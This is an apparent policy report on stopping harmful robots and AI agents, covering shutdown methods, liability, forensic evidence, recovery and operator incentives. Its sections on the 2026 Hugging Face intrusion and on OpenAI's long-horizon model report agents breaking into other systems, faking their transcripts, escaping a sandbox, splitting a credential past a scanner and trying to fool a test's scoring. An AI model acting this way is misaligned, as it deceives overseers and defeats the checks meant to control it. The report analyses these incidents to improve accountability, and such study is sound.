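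### What the 17 tests establish

Zhu and Wang built a working version and ran it through 17 cases. In the central cases, a worker had already scheduled an action when the order to stop arrived. The worker acknowledged the cancellation and then submitted the action anyway.

| What the operator did | Cases | Late action |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelled the task | 2 | Accepted in both |
| Also retired the permission, with no fence | 1 | Accepted |
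| Also put up a fence | 2 | Rejected in both |
| Put up a fence, then restarted the system | 1 | Rejected |
| Put up a fence while another process held out-of-date records | 1 | Rejected |

The other ten cases tested the verdicts and the record-keeping. Two with missing evidence were judged indeterminate, and two with an open task or an undelivered message were judged not quiescent. In another, work moved properly to a second valid permission and continued. All 17 cases ended as the designers had specified. A separately written checker confirmed every result and rejected all 44 records that the designers had falsified.

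The comparison isolates the cause well, since the worker did the same thing each time and only the fence differed. But everything ran locally, the "actions" were harmless entries in a file, and no real queue, payment company or supplier was involved. Zhu and Wang argue from the rules of such systems that an exited process or a revoked token is not enough, but they did not measure how often either fails. Their 17 successes show that the program follows its design, which isn't enough to estimate *q*. Their proof that a "quiescent" verdict is never wrong also assumes that the operator has listed every service the agent could have reached, which may be the hardest part.

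### Shutting down an agent and everything it started

Such a list has to exist before anything goes wrong. In *Safe AI Evaluation*, Lu (2026) proposes a procedure called coordinated shutdown for agents being tested. While the agents run, the test environment records each task they start, schedule or hand to another agent, and the permissions involved. When someone orders a stop, a controller uses the record to cancel running and waiting tasks, switch off schedules and withdraw access. A separate verifier then looks for anything still running or able to restart.

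The order of these steps can matter. An agent may have set up a program that starts a task if it stops receiving a regular signal from the agent. The controller then has to disable the program before stopping the agent, or the task will start. If a service has to keep running, a trusted replacement takes over before the agent stops.

Coordinated shutdown stops software in stages, and like any staged stop, it could become an excuse for delay. Lu's answer is that the verifier should check after the shutdown when the danger is immediate. That seems right for most agents, because someone can look for queued tasks while the process is off. The exception is an agent with a trigger that fires when a signal disappears. An operator who doesn't know whether such a trigger exists has to weigh that possibility against the harm the agent is doing now.

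Lu presents this as a design and reports no trial of it. The design relies on complete records, and if they have gaps, the operator may have to stop unrelated work to be safe. It also can't reverse changes the agent has already made to somebody else's system.

### What running down leaves open

An agent that has used up its computing budget is much like one whose process has exited. Its queued messages, timers and reservations are still there. It is more dangerous in one respect than the agent in the counterexample, because nobody has revoked its credentials, and a helper with a copy could go on using them. If a program is set to act when the agent's signal stops, running down will trigger it, possibly at night when nobody is watching.

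Expiry does better, but Zhu and Wang accept a lapsed permission as evidence of quiescence only if the service uses a trustworthy clock, allows for a stated amount of clock error, and applies the time limit to any work derived from the permission. Run-down by itself meets none of these conditions, so without other evidence the verdict after a run-down could at best be indeterminate.

A forced stop leaves the same queued tasks behind, but whoever ordered it knows when it happened and has a reason to look for what remains. An operator who lets an agent run down can also search, but first has to notice that it has stopped, and the agent will have had longer to start new tasks.

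### What an operator would need to measure

To decide whether to shut off a class of machines, such as one company's pavement robots, or let them run down, an operator would need figures from machines that have already gone wrong, because a fleet-wide average would make *r* too low. For *L*, the operator needs the full distribution of running times after a fault, since the right decision can differ for two robots with the same mean running time. *K* varies by place, so a company might keep separate figures for pavements, crossings and bus lanes.

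*q* is the easiest to measure, because a company can order practice stops and count the failures. If 30 in a row succeed, it can be about 95 per cent confident that *q* is below 10 per cent, and 300 in a row would lower the limit to about 1 per cent. The practice stops have to include robots with weak batteries and poor radio links, or the result won't apply to them. The company should interrupt software agents during their slowest tool calls, then check every outside service for late actions instead of trusting the framework's report.

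An operator can often decide without knowing *r* precisely. With *K* = 0.01, *q* = 0.1 and 5 hours left, stopping the robot is better if it would injure more than one person every 450 hours. A robot that has just knocked somebody down because of a faulty sensor is very probably more dangerous than that. A closer estimate of *r* would be hard to get because no company should leave faulty robots on the street to count injuries. The estimate would have to rely on near misses and on accidents where the operator was slow to act.

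## Who answers for the harm, and on what evidence

Cutting a robot's power is an act the operator may have to justify, but an operator who leaves the robot to run down can claim to have done nothing. If the robot then injures a second person, the victim will want to know whether that claim is a defence.

### Doing harm and allowing it

Moral philosophers distinguish doing harm from allowing it. On Philippa Foot's account, people do harm by starting or sustaining the events that lead to it, and allow harm by failing to interrupt events that something else started. Pushing a man into a river is doing harm, and declining to throw him a rope is allowing it. Most people think the push is worse and needs a much stronger excuse.

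James Rachels doubted that the difference between killing and letting die matters in itself. He imagined two men who each stand to inherit if a young cousin dies. One drowns the boy in his bath. The other comes in meaning to do the same, sees the boy slip and hit his head, and watches him drown. Rachels thought the second man was no better than the first. Defenders of the distinction reply that it matters in other cases, especially when a rescue would require great sacrifice or be dangerous. But an operator with a working stop command usually faces little sacrifice or danger in using it, so on either view it is hard to excuse leaving a robot to injure people.

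The operator is in a worse position than a stranger who sees a man drowning, because the operator sent the robot out and may still be choosing its route. English criminal law can hold people liable for ignoring a danger they started by accident. In *R v Miller* (1983), a squatter fell asleep with a lit cigarette, woke to find his mattress smouldering, and moved to another room. The House of Lords upheld his conviction for arson because he had created the danger and then failed to take steps within his power to deal with it.

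In *Fagan v Metropolitan Police Commissioner* (1969), a driver stopped with a wheel on a policeman's foot, perhaps by accident. When the policeman told him to move, he switched off the ignition and stayed where he was. The court treated keeping the wheel there as a continuing act, so he was guilty of assault even if he had not meant to drive onto the foot. An operator who knowingly leaves a robot's wheel on somebody's arm until the battery runs out is in much the same position. Cutting the power would not be enough unless somebody also moved the robot.

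Courts are unlikely to accept a company's defense that its robot chose its own path. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, cite a Canadian tribunal that rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. They add that negligence law requires a defendant to have foreseen only the kind of harm, not exactly how it would happen. So a company that knows its robots sometimes hit people cannot escape liability by showing that nobody could have predicted the particular turn that caused a collision.

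Having to answer for a decision does not make someone guilty. An operator may have a good reason to let a robot run for another ten seconds, such as letting it finish crossing a tram line. An operator who waits should be able to give a reason like this, not just say that the robot would have stopped by itself.

### When the operator could not stop it

After at least 150,000 commands to Galaxy 15 had failed, nobody could fairly blame Intelsat for waiting for the satellite to lose power. Any fault would lie in the earlier decision to launch a satellite that would keep transmitting without instructions. That decision may have been reasonable before 2010, but a manufacturer that made it today, knowing what happened to Galaxy 15, would find it harder to defend.

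The same reasoning applies to an operator whose stop command fails. If the company tested the command regularly and a rare fault blocked it, the company has a reasonable excuse. If it never tested the command, or let the robot's radio deteriorate, it is partly to blame for being unable to stop the robot. Blycha and colleagues go further, arguing that no responsible director could authorise an AI agent without some way to limit and revoke its authority. This seems right where the precaution is as simple as a login that expires.

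A machine may sometimes injure somebody even though everyone involved behaved reasonably. Philosophers call this a *responsibility gap*, because no person made the harmful decision and the machine that did cannot understand blame. The gap is usually small for a pavement robot, since someone chose its sensors, speed and stop command. It could be larger for a software agent that has learned behaviour nobody intended.

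In *Remedies for Robots*, Lemley and Casey (2019) suggest relying less on moral guilt and more on no-fault liability, which compensates victims without requiring them to prove that anyone was careless. This approach doesn't give victims anyone to blame, which is accurate if nobody behaved badly. It would also make it less important to decide whether the operator did harm or allowed it, though the question would still matter for criminal charges and punitive damages.

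### What each way of stopping does to evidence

A victim who claims the operator knew and did nothing has to prove it. How the machine stopped affects how much of the evidence survives.

Investigators collect digital evidence in *order of volatility*, starting with whatever will disappear first. The Internet Engineering Task Force's 2002 guidelines begin with the processor's registers and cache, followed by working memory and the list of running programs, then temporary files and disks, and finally archived copies. The guidelines advise investigators not to shut a computer down until they have finished collecting evidence.

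For a software agent, working memory may hold the text the model was using, its open connections and actions it had not yet logged. A power cut erases all of this. But an orderly shutdown can delete temporary files and may prompt a hostile program to destroy evidence, according to a 2006 guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Cutting the power avoids both problems but can corrupt open files. A staged stop, which copies the memory before cutting the power, can avoid many of these problems if the danger allows time for it.

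| Way of stopping | Working memory | Stored logs |
|---|---|---|
| Forced stop by power cut | Lost | Mostly survive, but open files may be damaged |
| Staged stop | Survives if someone copies it first | Survive |
| Run-down | Lost when the power goes | The machine may overwrite them before it stops |
| Expiry of a permission | Survives while the machine stays on | Survive if someone collects them in time |

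Letting a machine keep running can destroy more evidence than cutting its power. Suppose a robot stores eight hours of video and records over the oldest footage when its storage is full. If it knocks somebody down and runs for another ten hours, it will have erased the footage of the collision. Cutting its power right after the collision would have saved that footage. Protecting evidence is therefore a good reason to stop a server gradually rather than cut its power, but a weaker one for a robot whose important records are already on its disk.

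### What event recorders miss

Many cars carry an event data recorder, which stores data about a crash. American rules require these recorders to capture certain data, such as speed and braking in the last few seconds before impact. In December 2024 NHTSA adopted a rule lengthening that period from 5 seconds to 20. The recorder must lock the data if an airbag goes off in a frontal or side crash, but later events may overwrite data from a lesser crash.

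These rules suit collisions between vehicles better than collisions with people. One trigger for recording is a change in the car's speed of at least 8 kilometres an hour within 150 milliseconds. If a two-tonne car hits a 70-kilogram pedestrian at 30 kilometres an hour, the impact itself slows it by only about 1 kilometre an hour, so the recorder might store nothing. Even if it did store something, the required data would cover little more than the first fraction of a second after impact, whereas the Cruise car began dragging the woman nearly two seconds after hitting her. Investigators could use the robotaxi's own video and logs, which are much fuller than an ordinary car's.

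The United Nations regulation on automated lane-keeping requires a second kind of recorder. It logs when the automation switches on or off, signals the driver to take over, or begins a minimal risk manoeuvre. These records help establish whether the car or the driver was in control. For a robotaxi or a delivery robot, investigators would also need to know what a remote employee saw and what commands they gave.

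### Reconstructing the Hugging Face intrusion

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face tested how well investigators could reconstruct the actions of a large group of agents. Staff had also considered stopping a related run and advised against it. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's technical report.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | After a security alert, OpenAI's on-call staff advise that a test run need not stop |
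| 5 July | OpenAI takes a compromised server offline and preserves its storage |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its tests of hacking ability |
| 11–13 July | Agents from those tests break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack, not knowing whose model was responsible |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the attack affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to investigate its agents |
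| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack and stops the tests |
| 21 July | OpenAI publicly accepts that its models were responsible |

OpenAI connected the break-in at Hugging Face to its own agents nine days after it began and four days after Hugging Face announced it. The two companies made the connection by comparing records, and neither could have been nearly as sure from its own records alone. OpenAI had found Hugging Face credentials among its agents' files, and Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because an intruder had taken them. In its investigation, Hugging Face also found the address of one of OpenAI's servers and an outside account that the agents had used for storage.

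Nobody has established what stopped most of the agents. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, investigated with Redwood Research, an AI safety group. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), many of the agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment, at about 01:30 UTC on 12 July. METR thinks an outside process probably ended them, because it found no sign that they expected to run out of budget together, but it did not examine the ends of their transcripts. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

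This makes it hard to credit anyone for the stop. If an OpenAI employee ended those runs because of suspicious activity, the company knew more at the time than its account suggests. If a routine process ended them, the attack shrank by luck. A log entry recording the cause would settle which explanation is right.

### The records and their weaknesses

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. Commercial models refused to process the attack commands, so the company ran a freely available model on its own computers and finished in hours what would normally take days. A later Hugging Face account, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), puts the total at about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. Hugging Face recovered them from logs that the agents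 had left on an outside system. If a routine wipe had erased those logs, Hugging Face would have known much less about the attack.

METR's two main sources were a copy of the message board that the agents had set up, with more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning. To check for gaps, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had sent each one. They concluded that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity on the board.

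There were several weaknesses:

- Some agents' software environments had reset, which erased their recent history.
- About 7 per cent of the transcripts contained faked results, because agents had found a way to run one command while appearing to run another. The fakes that METR found were small and obvious tests.
- OpenAI copied the board on 20 July. Agents had gained control of the system that held it by the day before, so they could have altered messages, though METR thinks this unlikely.
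- The investigators had six days on site and relied on AI agents to read most of the material. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack.

OpenAI reports that it preserved the server's storage on 5 July, but METR reports that a switch to a fresh server on 6 July erased all the older messages on the board. Both could be true, since OpenAI could have kept the old disk while giving its agents an empty one. METR saw only one transcript from before the switch and no board messages from the ten days leading up to it, so it had to rely on OpenAI's assurance that nothing critical was missing.

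Investigators also reached different conclusions about the agents' motive depending on which records they had. Hugging Face saw the agents' actions and concluded that they were trying to steal the answers to their test. METR could read the agents' reasoning and found that they were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked so that they could fool it. The damage was the same, but a company trying to prevent a repeat would need to know which account was right.

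### What the people knew

METR's work covers the agents' behaviour much better than OpenAI's. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary for Redwood titled *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, lists the matters outside the agreed scope, including how well OpenAI's safeguards worked and how it investigated. OpenAI chose the dates to cover and could redact non-public information, although METR says the redactions left out nothing important to its conclusions except where its report notes otherwise. The public therefore depends mainly on OpenAI for what its staff knew and when.

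By OpenAI's account, the staff who responded to the alert on 27 June linked it to agents using a server as a message board and as a route into other parts of the network, but advised that stopping the run was not necessary. This is the closest the case comes to an operator who knew what the system was doing, could have stopped it and did not. But the break-in came from runs that OpenAI launched after 7 July, so stopping the June run might not have prevented it.

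Restarting the tests matters more, and it was an act rather than an omission. OpenAI had blocked the weaknesses it knew about by then, which counts in its favour. But it says the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not yet see the significance of the message board, which the on-call staff had noticed ten days before the restart. Courts often treat what employees learn in the course of their work as known to the company. If a court did so here, OpenAI could not excuse the restart by saying the information had not reached the right people.

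Nobody at OpenAI seems to have known about the break-in while it was happening. If so, OpenAI did not decide to let the agents keep running, but it may be at fault for failing to watch them. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that models were escaping their test environments. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some of these signs could have led it to respond earlier.

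Prosecutors and regulators have more power than invited researchers to find out what happened. In early August, 15 state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve everything related to the intrusion, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). Forkast reports that their letter warned of sanctions if OpenAI did not comply. The Alabama Attorney General's office (2026) announced on 24 August that it had issued a subpoena. According to Blycha and colleagues, California sued on 16 November, alleging that OpenAI endangered the public by testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, and that it misled people about safety. The court has not ruled on these allegations, but the case could bring out evidence about the decisions in June and July.

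### Ordering a shutdown or a change

A court can order a defendant to pay, to stop doing something, or to do something new. Lemley and Casey point out that a judge cannot usefully give such an order to a robot, which follows instructions only if someone has turned them into code. The judge has to order the robot's owner or designer to act, and that person has to translate the order.

Some court orders are much easier to translate into a robot's behaviour than others. "Drive more carefully near pedestrians" leaves the company to decide how near, how slowly, and what the robot should do when a pavement is full. A change that protects pedestrians might also leave more robots stranded on crossings. An order to switch off a particular robot is far clearer, and an inspector can check compliance in a minute, which may tempt judges to order shutdowns too readily. Taking a whole fleet off the streets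 could cause more accidents if people replaced the robots with vans, so a court should at least ask whether the fault is in one robot or in the design.

A court or company might withdraw a software agent's legal authority as well as cut its power. Blycha and colleagues propose a register in which each AI system belongs to an identified person or company. Software would check the agent's actions in real time against a machine-readable legal document. Revoking the agent's authority would then serve as what they call a "legal kill switch".

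A shared register of withdrawn authority could help with the purchasing agent that ordered 500 chairs. A company that withdraws an agent's authority without telling its suppliers may still have to honour later orders, because the suppliers had reason to think the agent could still order on its behalf. If every supplier checked the register, an order that arrived after the withdrawal would bind neither the company nor the supplier. The register would also show when the company withdrew the agent's authority.

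Revoking authority through a register would have done little to stop the agents that attacked Hugging Face. They never had authority to enter its systems and used other people's credentials to do so, and an intruder has no reason to consult a register. Blycha and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme is limited by participants outside it, and they list practical testing among the open questions. Revoking authority is best seen as a way to settle who answers for an agent's dealings with honest businesses, while someone else cuts off its access.

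### Punishment or prevention

Lemley and Casey raise the possibility of a "robot death penalty" and note that owners have already taken some misbehaving robots offline for good. They describe it as a kind of specific deterrence, which normally means discouraging an offender from doing the same thing again. But a robot that never runs again makes no further decisions that could be deterred. The shutdown instead achieves *incapacitation*, meaning that the robot can no longer hurt anyone.

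They also note that a sanction can deter a robot only if its software takes the sanction into account. Switching a robot off during training can even teach it something nobody intended. They describe engineers who were training a drone to fly towards the centre of a circle. Whenever it strayed outside, the engineers switched it off and carried it back in to start again. The drone learned that leaving the circle was a good way to get closer to the centre. The engineers puzzled over its behaviour for a long time before realising that carrying it back had affected what it learned.

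Punishment can also express condemnation or comfort a victim. Christina Mulligan, a law professor whom Lemley and Casey cite, argues that we should punish robots if doing so gives injured people the right psychological benefit. That might justify letting a victim watch a robot be crushed. But the company would lose only the price of one robot, and the same software might still be running the rest of its fleet. The victim might also feel that justice had been done before anyone had investigated the people who chose to keep the robot running.

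Destroying the robot would also destroy evidence. OpenAI handled its model more sensibly. It says it deactivated and encrypted the model and restricted access for researchers, but does not say it deleted it (OpenAI 2026). This reduces the danger while leaving something for a court to examine. However, it also meant that METR could not question the model. A court that wanted independent tests would have to order access under strict controls.

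Shutting down a harmful system makes sense as prevention and doesn't require a finding that the system deserved it. Any deserved punishment should fall on people or companies, because they can understand the reason for it and a large enough fine may change their behavior.

### Recording the decision

Much of the dispute about whether waiting is an act would matter less if operators had to record the decision to wait. After any alert about serious harm, the record would need to include:

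- when the alert came and who saw it;
- which ways of stopping were available, and when the operator last tested them;
- who decided to stop the system, wait or restart it, and for what reason;
- when someone would review a decision to wait;
- when the activity ended and what ended it.

Software could record most of the times automatically, so nobody would have to write a report before pressing the stop button. The operator should keep the record on a separate system that the machine cannot alter, because agents in one case faked parts of their own transcripts. An outside body should be able to read the record without the operator choosing which dates it sees. Regulators would then be less likely to find out late what a company's employees already knew, as they did with Cruise.

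The time of the first alert also matters legally, because the AI Kill Switch Act would give a company 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it. A lawyer might argue that OpenAI became aware on 27 June, 19 July or 20 July, depending on what counts as the incident and whose knowledge counts as the company's.

Some operators would leave the record blank or write down a reason afterwards. A law could discourage this by having courts presume that an operator chose to let its system run if the operator knew the system was causing harm, had a working way to stop it and recorded no decision. The operator could rebut the presumption by showing, for example, that the only person on duty was busy helping the victim.

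## What can be restarted, recovered or undone

After a harmful system stops, its operator may want the machine back, its customers may want the service restored, and the people it harmed may want the damage reversed. People call all three recovery, but one can happen without the others. If a delivery robot breaks a pedestrian's shoulder, the company can collect the robot and send another to complete the delivery that same afternoon, while the pedestrian is still injured.

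| Way of stopping | Getting the machine back | Restoring the service | Undoing what it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced stop | Usually possible, but an abrupt power cut can damage it | Service ends without warning | Limits new effects, but may leave tasks half-finished |
| Staged stop | Best chance, if it reaches a safe state | Allows time to hand work to a replacement | Can finish or reverse open tasks |
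| Expiry | Machine usually stays intact | Users can prepare if they know the date | May interrupt a task; effects build up until the deadline |
| Run-down | May strand or ruin the machine | Service ends at an unpredictable time | Usually leaves the most to undo |

### Getting the machine back

A flat battery is usually a minor problem for a pavement robot, since an employee can fetch the robot and charge it. But very low voltage can permanently damage lithium-ion cells, and recharging them afterward can start a fire. A protection circuit normally disconnects the battery before that point. The cells still lose charge slowly after that, so a robot that lies in a ditch for months may need a new battery.

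Running down is worse for a machine that nobody can reach. An unpowered boat drifts and cannot steer away from rocks or report its position. In June 2018 a dust storm on Mars blocked the sunlight that NASA's Opportunity rover needed to charge its batteries. The rover stopped communicating, and NASA ended the mission in February 2019 after months of unanswered commands. Galaxy 15 recovered because losing power reset it and made it respond to commands again, but few faults clear that way.

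A forced stop can damage a machine. A robot arm that brakes abruptly may strain its gears or drop what it is holding. If a computer loses power while rewriting its start-up software, it may never start again. Designers can prevent some of this damage, for example with a small reserve battery that lets the computer finish writing.

The machine's value should rarely decide whether to shut it off while people are in danger. A pavement robot is cheap enough that the risk of breaking it is a poor reason to delay stopping it. The risk of damage deserves more weight for a satellite that costs hundreds of millions of dollars and is only causing radio interference.

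### A half-finished booking

Operators can usually recover a software agent more easily than a robot. They can save a *checkpoint*, a copy of the agent's state at a particular moment, and later return the agent to that state, which is called a *rollback*. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes the agent's accumulated information, which an operator can always roll back, from its changes to the outside world, which may be only partly reversible.

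Suppose an agent is booking a trip. It buys a flight, and the airline confirms the purchase. It then asks a hotel for a room, but the operator cuts the agent's power before the hotel replies. The hotel may have booked the room and taken payment, or it may never have received the request.

If an operator restarts an agent from a checkpoint saved before it bought a flight, the agent will have no record of the purchase and may buy a second ticket. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with long-term memory, lists duplicated actions among the failures that can follow a restart. A replay log does not fully solve the problem because, as *Agent libOS* (2026) points out, it cannot by itself guarantee what happens at an outside service.

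A safer recovery would go like this:

1. Keep the agent off, and ask the hotel whether it has a booking under the request's reference number.
2. If it has none, send the request again with the same number, so that the hotel books only one room even if both requests arrive.
3. If the hotel is full, offer the customer a different one.
4. If the customer no longer wants to go, cancel the bookings. If the airline keeps a £30 fee, the customer gets back £150 of the £180.

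Cancelling the flight is a *compensating transaction*, a new action that offsets an earlier one without necessarily restoring the original position. In a similar travel example, Microsoft's *Compensating Transaction pattern*, a guide for software engineers, recommends letting the customer decide whether to accept another hotel or cancel the flights. It also warns that compensation can fail partway through and sometimes needs a person to complete it. The software should therefore record its progress and make each step safe to repeat.

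A staged stop could have avoided most of this work by waiting a few seconds for the hotel's reply. If the agent had instead run out of computing budget at the same point, the booking would have been left in the same confused state, but people might not have noticed until the free-cancellation period had passed.

Designers can also delay irreversible steps until all the critical checks have succeeded, as Microsoft advises. An agent would then reserve a refundable room before buying a non-refundable flight. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes deciding in advance which actions an operator can compensate for, fully or in part, and requiring explicit authorisation for the rest. Such precautions may be uncommon. Only 27 of the 435 works coded for *Always-On Agents* offer any rollback mechanism, although these are published works,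 not products in use.

### Changes that other people have built on

Putting everything back exactly as it was is harder than compensating for it. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three requirements:

- a complete record of the earlier state exists;
- whoever is restoring it already has the authority to do so, without anyone else's help;
- no outsider has seen, received or acted on the change.

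The flight purchase fails this test because only the airline can alter its own booking records, and it has already acted on the request.

Even when all three requirements seem to hold, restoring a saved copy can destroy someone else's work. Waghmare and Sufi tested this with small text files that an agent had edited. When another writer had since changed the same file, restoring the saved copy brought back the original text but erased the later work. A merging procedure kept both writers' changes when they were in separate paragraphs, but left overlapping changes unresolved. In a database test, deleting a table the agent had created also erased a row someone had added afterward. The database then looked exactly as it had before the agent acted, so a quick check would not have revealed the loss.

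These few constructed cases show that the problem can occur, but not how often it does. They still give operators a reason not to let a harmful agent run down, since each extra hour gives other people more time to build on its mistakes. Database engineers have long faced a similar problem, because undoing one transaction forces them to undo every later transaction that relied on it. *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions* presents compensation as a way to avoid undoing the later transactions.

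Waghmare and Sufi also drafted ratings for 536 tools that agents can use. They rated 203 as doing more than reading information and put 115 of those in the strictest class, which includes sending content to outsiders. The ratings are rough. When Sufi reviewed 148 of them with AI assistance, only 75 of the new ratings matched the draft, and nearly all the others were stricter.

### When a widely used model disappears

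Shutting down a model that thousands of companies use could interrupt far more work than stopping one booking agent. Gary Barlet of Illumio, a cybersecurity company, told ITPro that losing a model could disrupt workflows overnight, and that triggering a kill switch too readily could cause economic harm. IT Brew's *Why an AI 'kill switch' is complicated* says that when AI is part of a company's business software, it may be unclear whether the vendor or the customer should decide to shut it off.

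The American export controls of June 2026 were a small test of this worry. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government ordered the company to stop foreign nationals from using two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality immediately, so it cut off everyone. It had about 90 minutes to comply, according to NDTV's *90 Minutes To Shutdown*.

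Mint's *Indian AI startups confront new risks after Anthropic pulls Fable 5* reports that a medical AI group at Ashoka University had to drop its plan to evaluate Fable 5 and went back to an older Anthropic model, Opus 4.8. Akshat Jain, who runs a property-technology startup, told Mint it was fortunate that the model had been out for only three days, because after a month people would have built workflows, teams and budgets around it.

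The disruption was probably mild because older models stayed available and few users had come to depend on Fable 5. The sudden loss of a model that hospitals had used for a year could be much worse.

Governments and large customers can reduce that risk by requiring fallback arrangements. For example, a hospital that uses a model to sort referral letters might have to keep a second model ready, or enough trained staff to sort the urgent letters by hand. ITPro quotes security vendors who advise companies to list the processes that depend on each model, plan a fallback for the important ones and avoid relying on a single provider. A regulator could make these steps mandatory for essential services. Lieu's bill already asks the Secretary to consider rules on backups.

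Small companies would find it harder to keep a backup, since they are more likely to depend on one model and have less money to maintain another. A backup may fail if it shares the fault that led to the shutdown, or if every customer switches to it within the same hour. A rule requiring backups would therefore need to include practice switches under realistic demand. Even so, possible disruption is a better reason to prepare customers than to leave a harmful model on.

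### AI debris

Some effects last even when customers have moved to another system and nothing remains in a queue. Frimpong (2026), in *AI Debris*, argues that organisations wrongly treat withdrawing an AI system as a purely technical step, when its procedures, data and habits can outlast it. He divides this "debris" into six domains:

- *Legitimacy*: outsiders still distrust the organisation.
- *Accountability*: nobody has clear responsibility for putting things right.
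- *Capability*: staff have lost the skill to do the work without the system.
- *Data*: records still contain the system's classifications.
- *Procedural*: working routines still assume that its output exists.
- *Equity*: identifiable people still suffer from its past decisions.

Suppose a council switches off a program that wrongly marked some benefit claimants as likely fraudsters. This does not correct the claimants' files, and officials may keep refusing their claims while the marks remain. Restoring an old copy of the database could erase genuine claims made since the copy was saved.

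The paper is conceptual, and Frimpong does not measure how common or severe any of these effects are. In one of his two illustrative cases, Amazon abandoned an experimental recruiting tool that had learned to mark down CVs containing the word "women's", but Frimpong acknowledges that there is no evidence on whether it affected the company's hiring afterward.

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal is better documented. A parliamentary inquiry found that the tax authority, which used an algorithm to flag possible fraud, had wrongly accused about 26,000 families. Government reports in 2021 showed that fewer than half of the recognised victims had received compensation. This is good evidence that ending a system does not repair the harm it did, but weaker evidence that the system's routines outlive it, because much of the suffering came from decisions officials made while the algorithm was in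 use.

Frimpong proposes a withdrawal checklist that includes preserving the system's decisions, checking records for contamination, keeping an appeals process open and naming someone responsible for the remaining problems. Most of this can happen after the system is off, so these problems are rarely a reason to delay a shutdown. Lost skills are the main exception. If staff can no longer do essential work themselves, the organisation may need a replacement before it can safely shut the system off.

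### Deciding to restart

A machine that has run down may go back to work before anyone decides it should. An employee who finds a robot with a flat battery and puts it on its charging dock could send it out again with the same faulty sensor. The company can prevent this by also withdrawing the robot's permission to drive, so that restarting it takes a deliberate decision, as the BSI standard requires for radio-controlled machines.

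In 2026, OpenAI had to decide whether to restart internal use of a model designed to work alone for very long periods. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an evaluation in which the company told the model to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service, although the benchmark's instructions called for a public submission on GitHub, a code-sharing site. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the restricted environment meant to block outside access, and then posted to GitHub. In another incident, the model split a login credential into pieces to get it past a security scanner.

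OpenAI paused access to the model after incidents like these, but the pause could not undo the GitHub post. Although the company closed the post quickly, other participants had already used the method, and six later record submissions cite it. Exact restoration was by then impossible under Waghmare and Sufi's last requirement, which is that no outsider has seen the change.

Before restoring limited access, OpenAI took several steps:

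- It built new tests from the incidents.
- It trained the model to remember instructions better during long tasks.
- It added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session.
- It made sessions easier for users to inspect.
- It replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards in place.

The replay is a sensible condition for restarting the model because it tests the safeguards against the failures that led to the pause. But OpenAI reports only that the safeguards caught "considerably more" misaligned actions and that the ones they missed were of low severity. It does not give a catch rate, a pass mark, or exact dates for the pause or the restart. It also does not say whether an outside reviewer approved the restart or what would make it pause the model again.

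One of the missed actions seems more serious than that rating suggests. The model issued a command that would have ended every process it had permission to kill, and the command failed only because it timed out. Perhaps nothing important was running, but a reviewer should judge what the model tried to do as well as what happened. The monitor lets the user resume a paused session after a false alarm. Since that user presumably wants the task finished, someone else should decide whether to resume in serious cases.

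OpenAI says it saw no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the several weeks after the restart. It published this account on 20 July, the day it traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents. The attack came from separate tests, so it does not contradict OpenAI's claim. However, the delay in tracing it makes the claim less reassuring, because OpenAI may not notice problems promptly.

Anthropic could restore Fable 5 on 1 July only after the government lifted its order. The restored model has a new classifier, a program that screens requests for danger. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the classifier blocked the reported way around the model's safeguards in over 99 per cent of cases. That figure covers only the technique that prompted the order, and a different one might still work. Government researchers also tested the safeguards. Anthropic acknowledges that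 the classifier blocks more harmless coding requests than before.

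## What operators and designers gain from each rule

A company that keeps a faulty machine running, or restarts it too early, collects the income while strangers bear much of the risk. A rule about stopping is more likely to work if companies also gain from obeying it.

### When it pays to keep running

This example is the report's own, and its figures are invented. A fleet of 50 delivery robots makes a profit of $500 an hour. Its operator learns of a software fault that gives the fleet a 2 per cent chance each hour of causing $100,000 of damage. If that happens, there is a 20 per cent chance that a court will hold the operator liable.

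The expected damage is 0.02 × $100,000 = $2,000 an hour, but the operator expects to pay only a fifth of it, or $400. It is therefore $100 an hour better off if it keeps the fleet running, even though the damage is four times the profit. An operator that looks only at money will carry on as long as

profit per hour > chance of an accident × damage × chance of having to pay

With these figures, it would stop only if the chance of having to pay rose above 25 per cent.

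The operator has a much stronger incentive to stop a robot when only that one is faulty. Stopping it costs the operator a fiftieth of its profit, or $10 an hour, and saves $400 in expected liability. The danger is a fault that every robot shares, because the operator then has to give up all its income to remove the risk. Cruise faced that choice in 2023 and kept its other cars on the road.

Different legal rules change what the operator expects to pay for each further hour:

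| Rule | Expected cost per hour | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|
| The operator pays only if the victim proves fault | $400 | Keep running |
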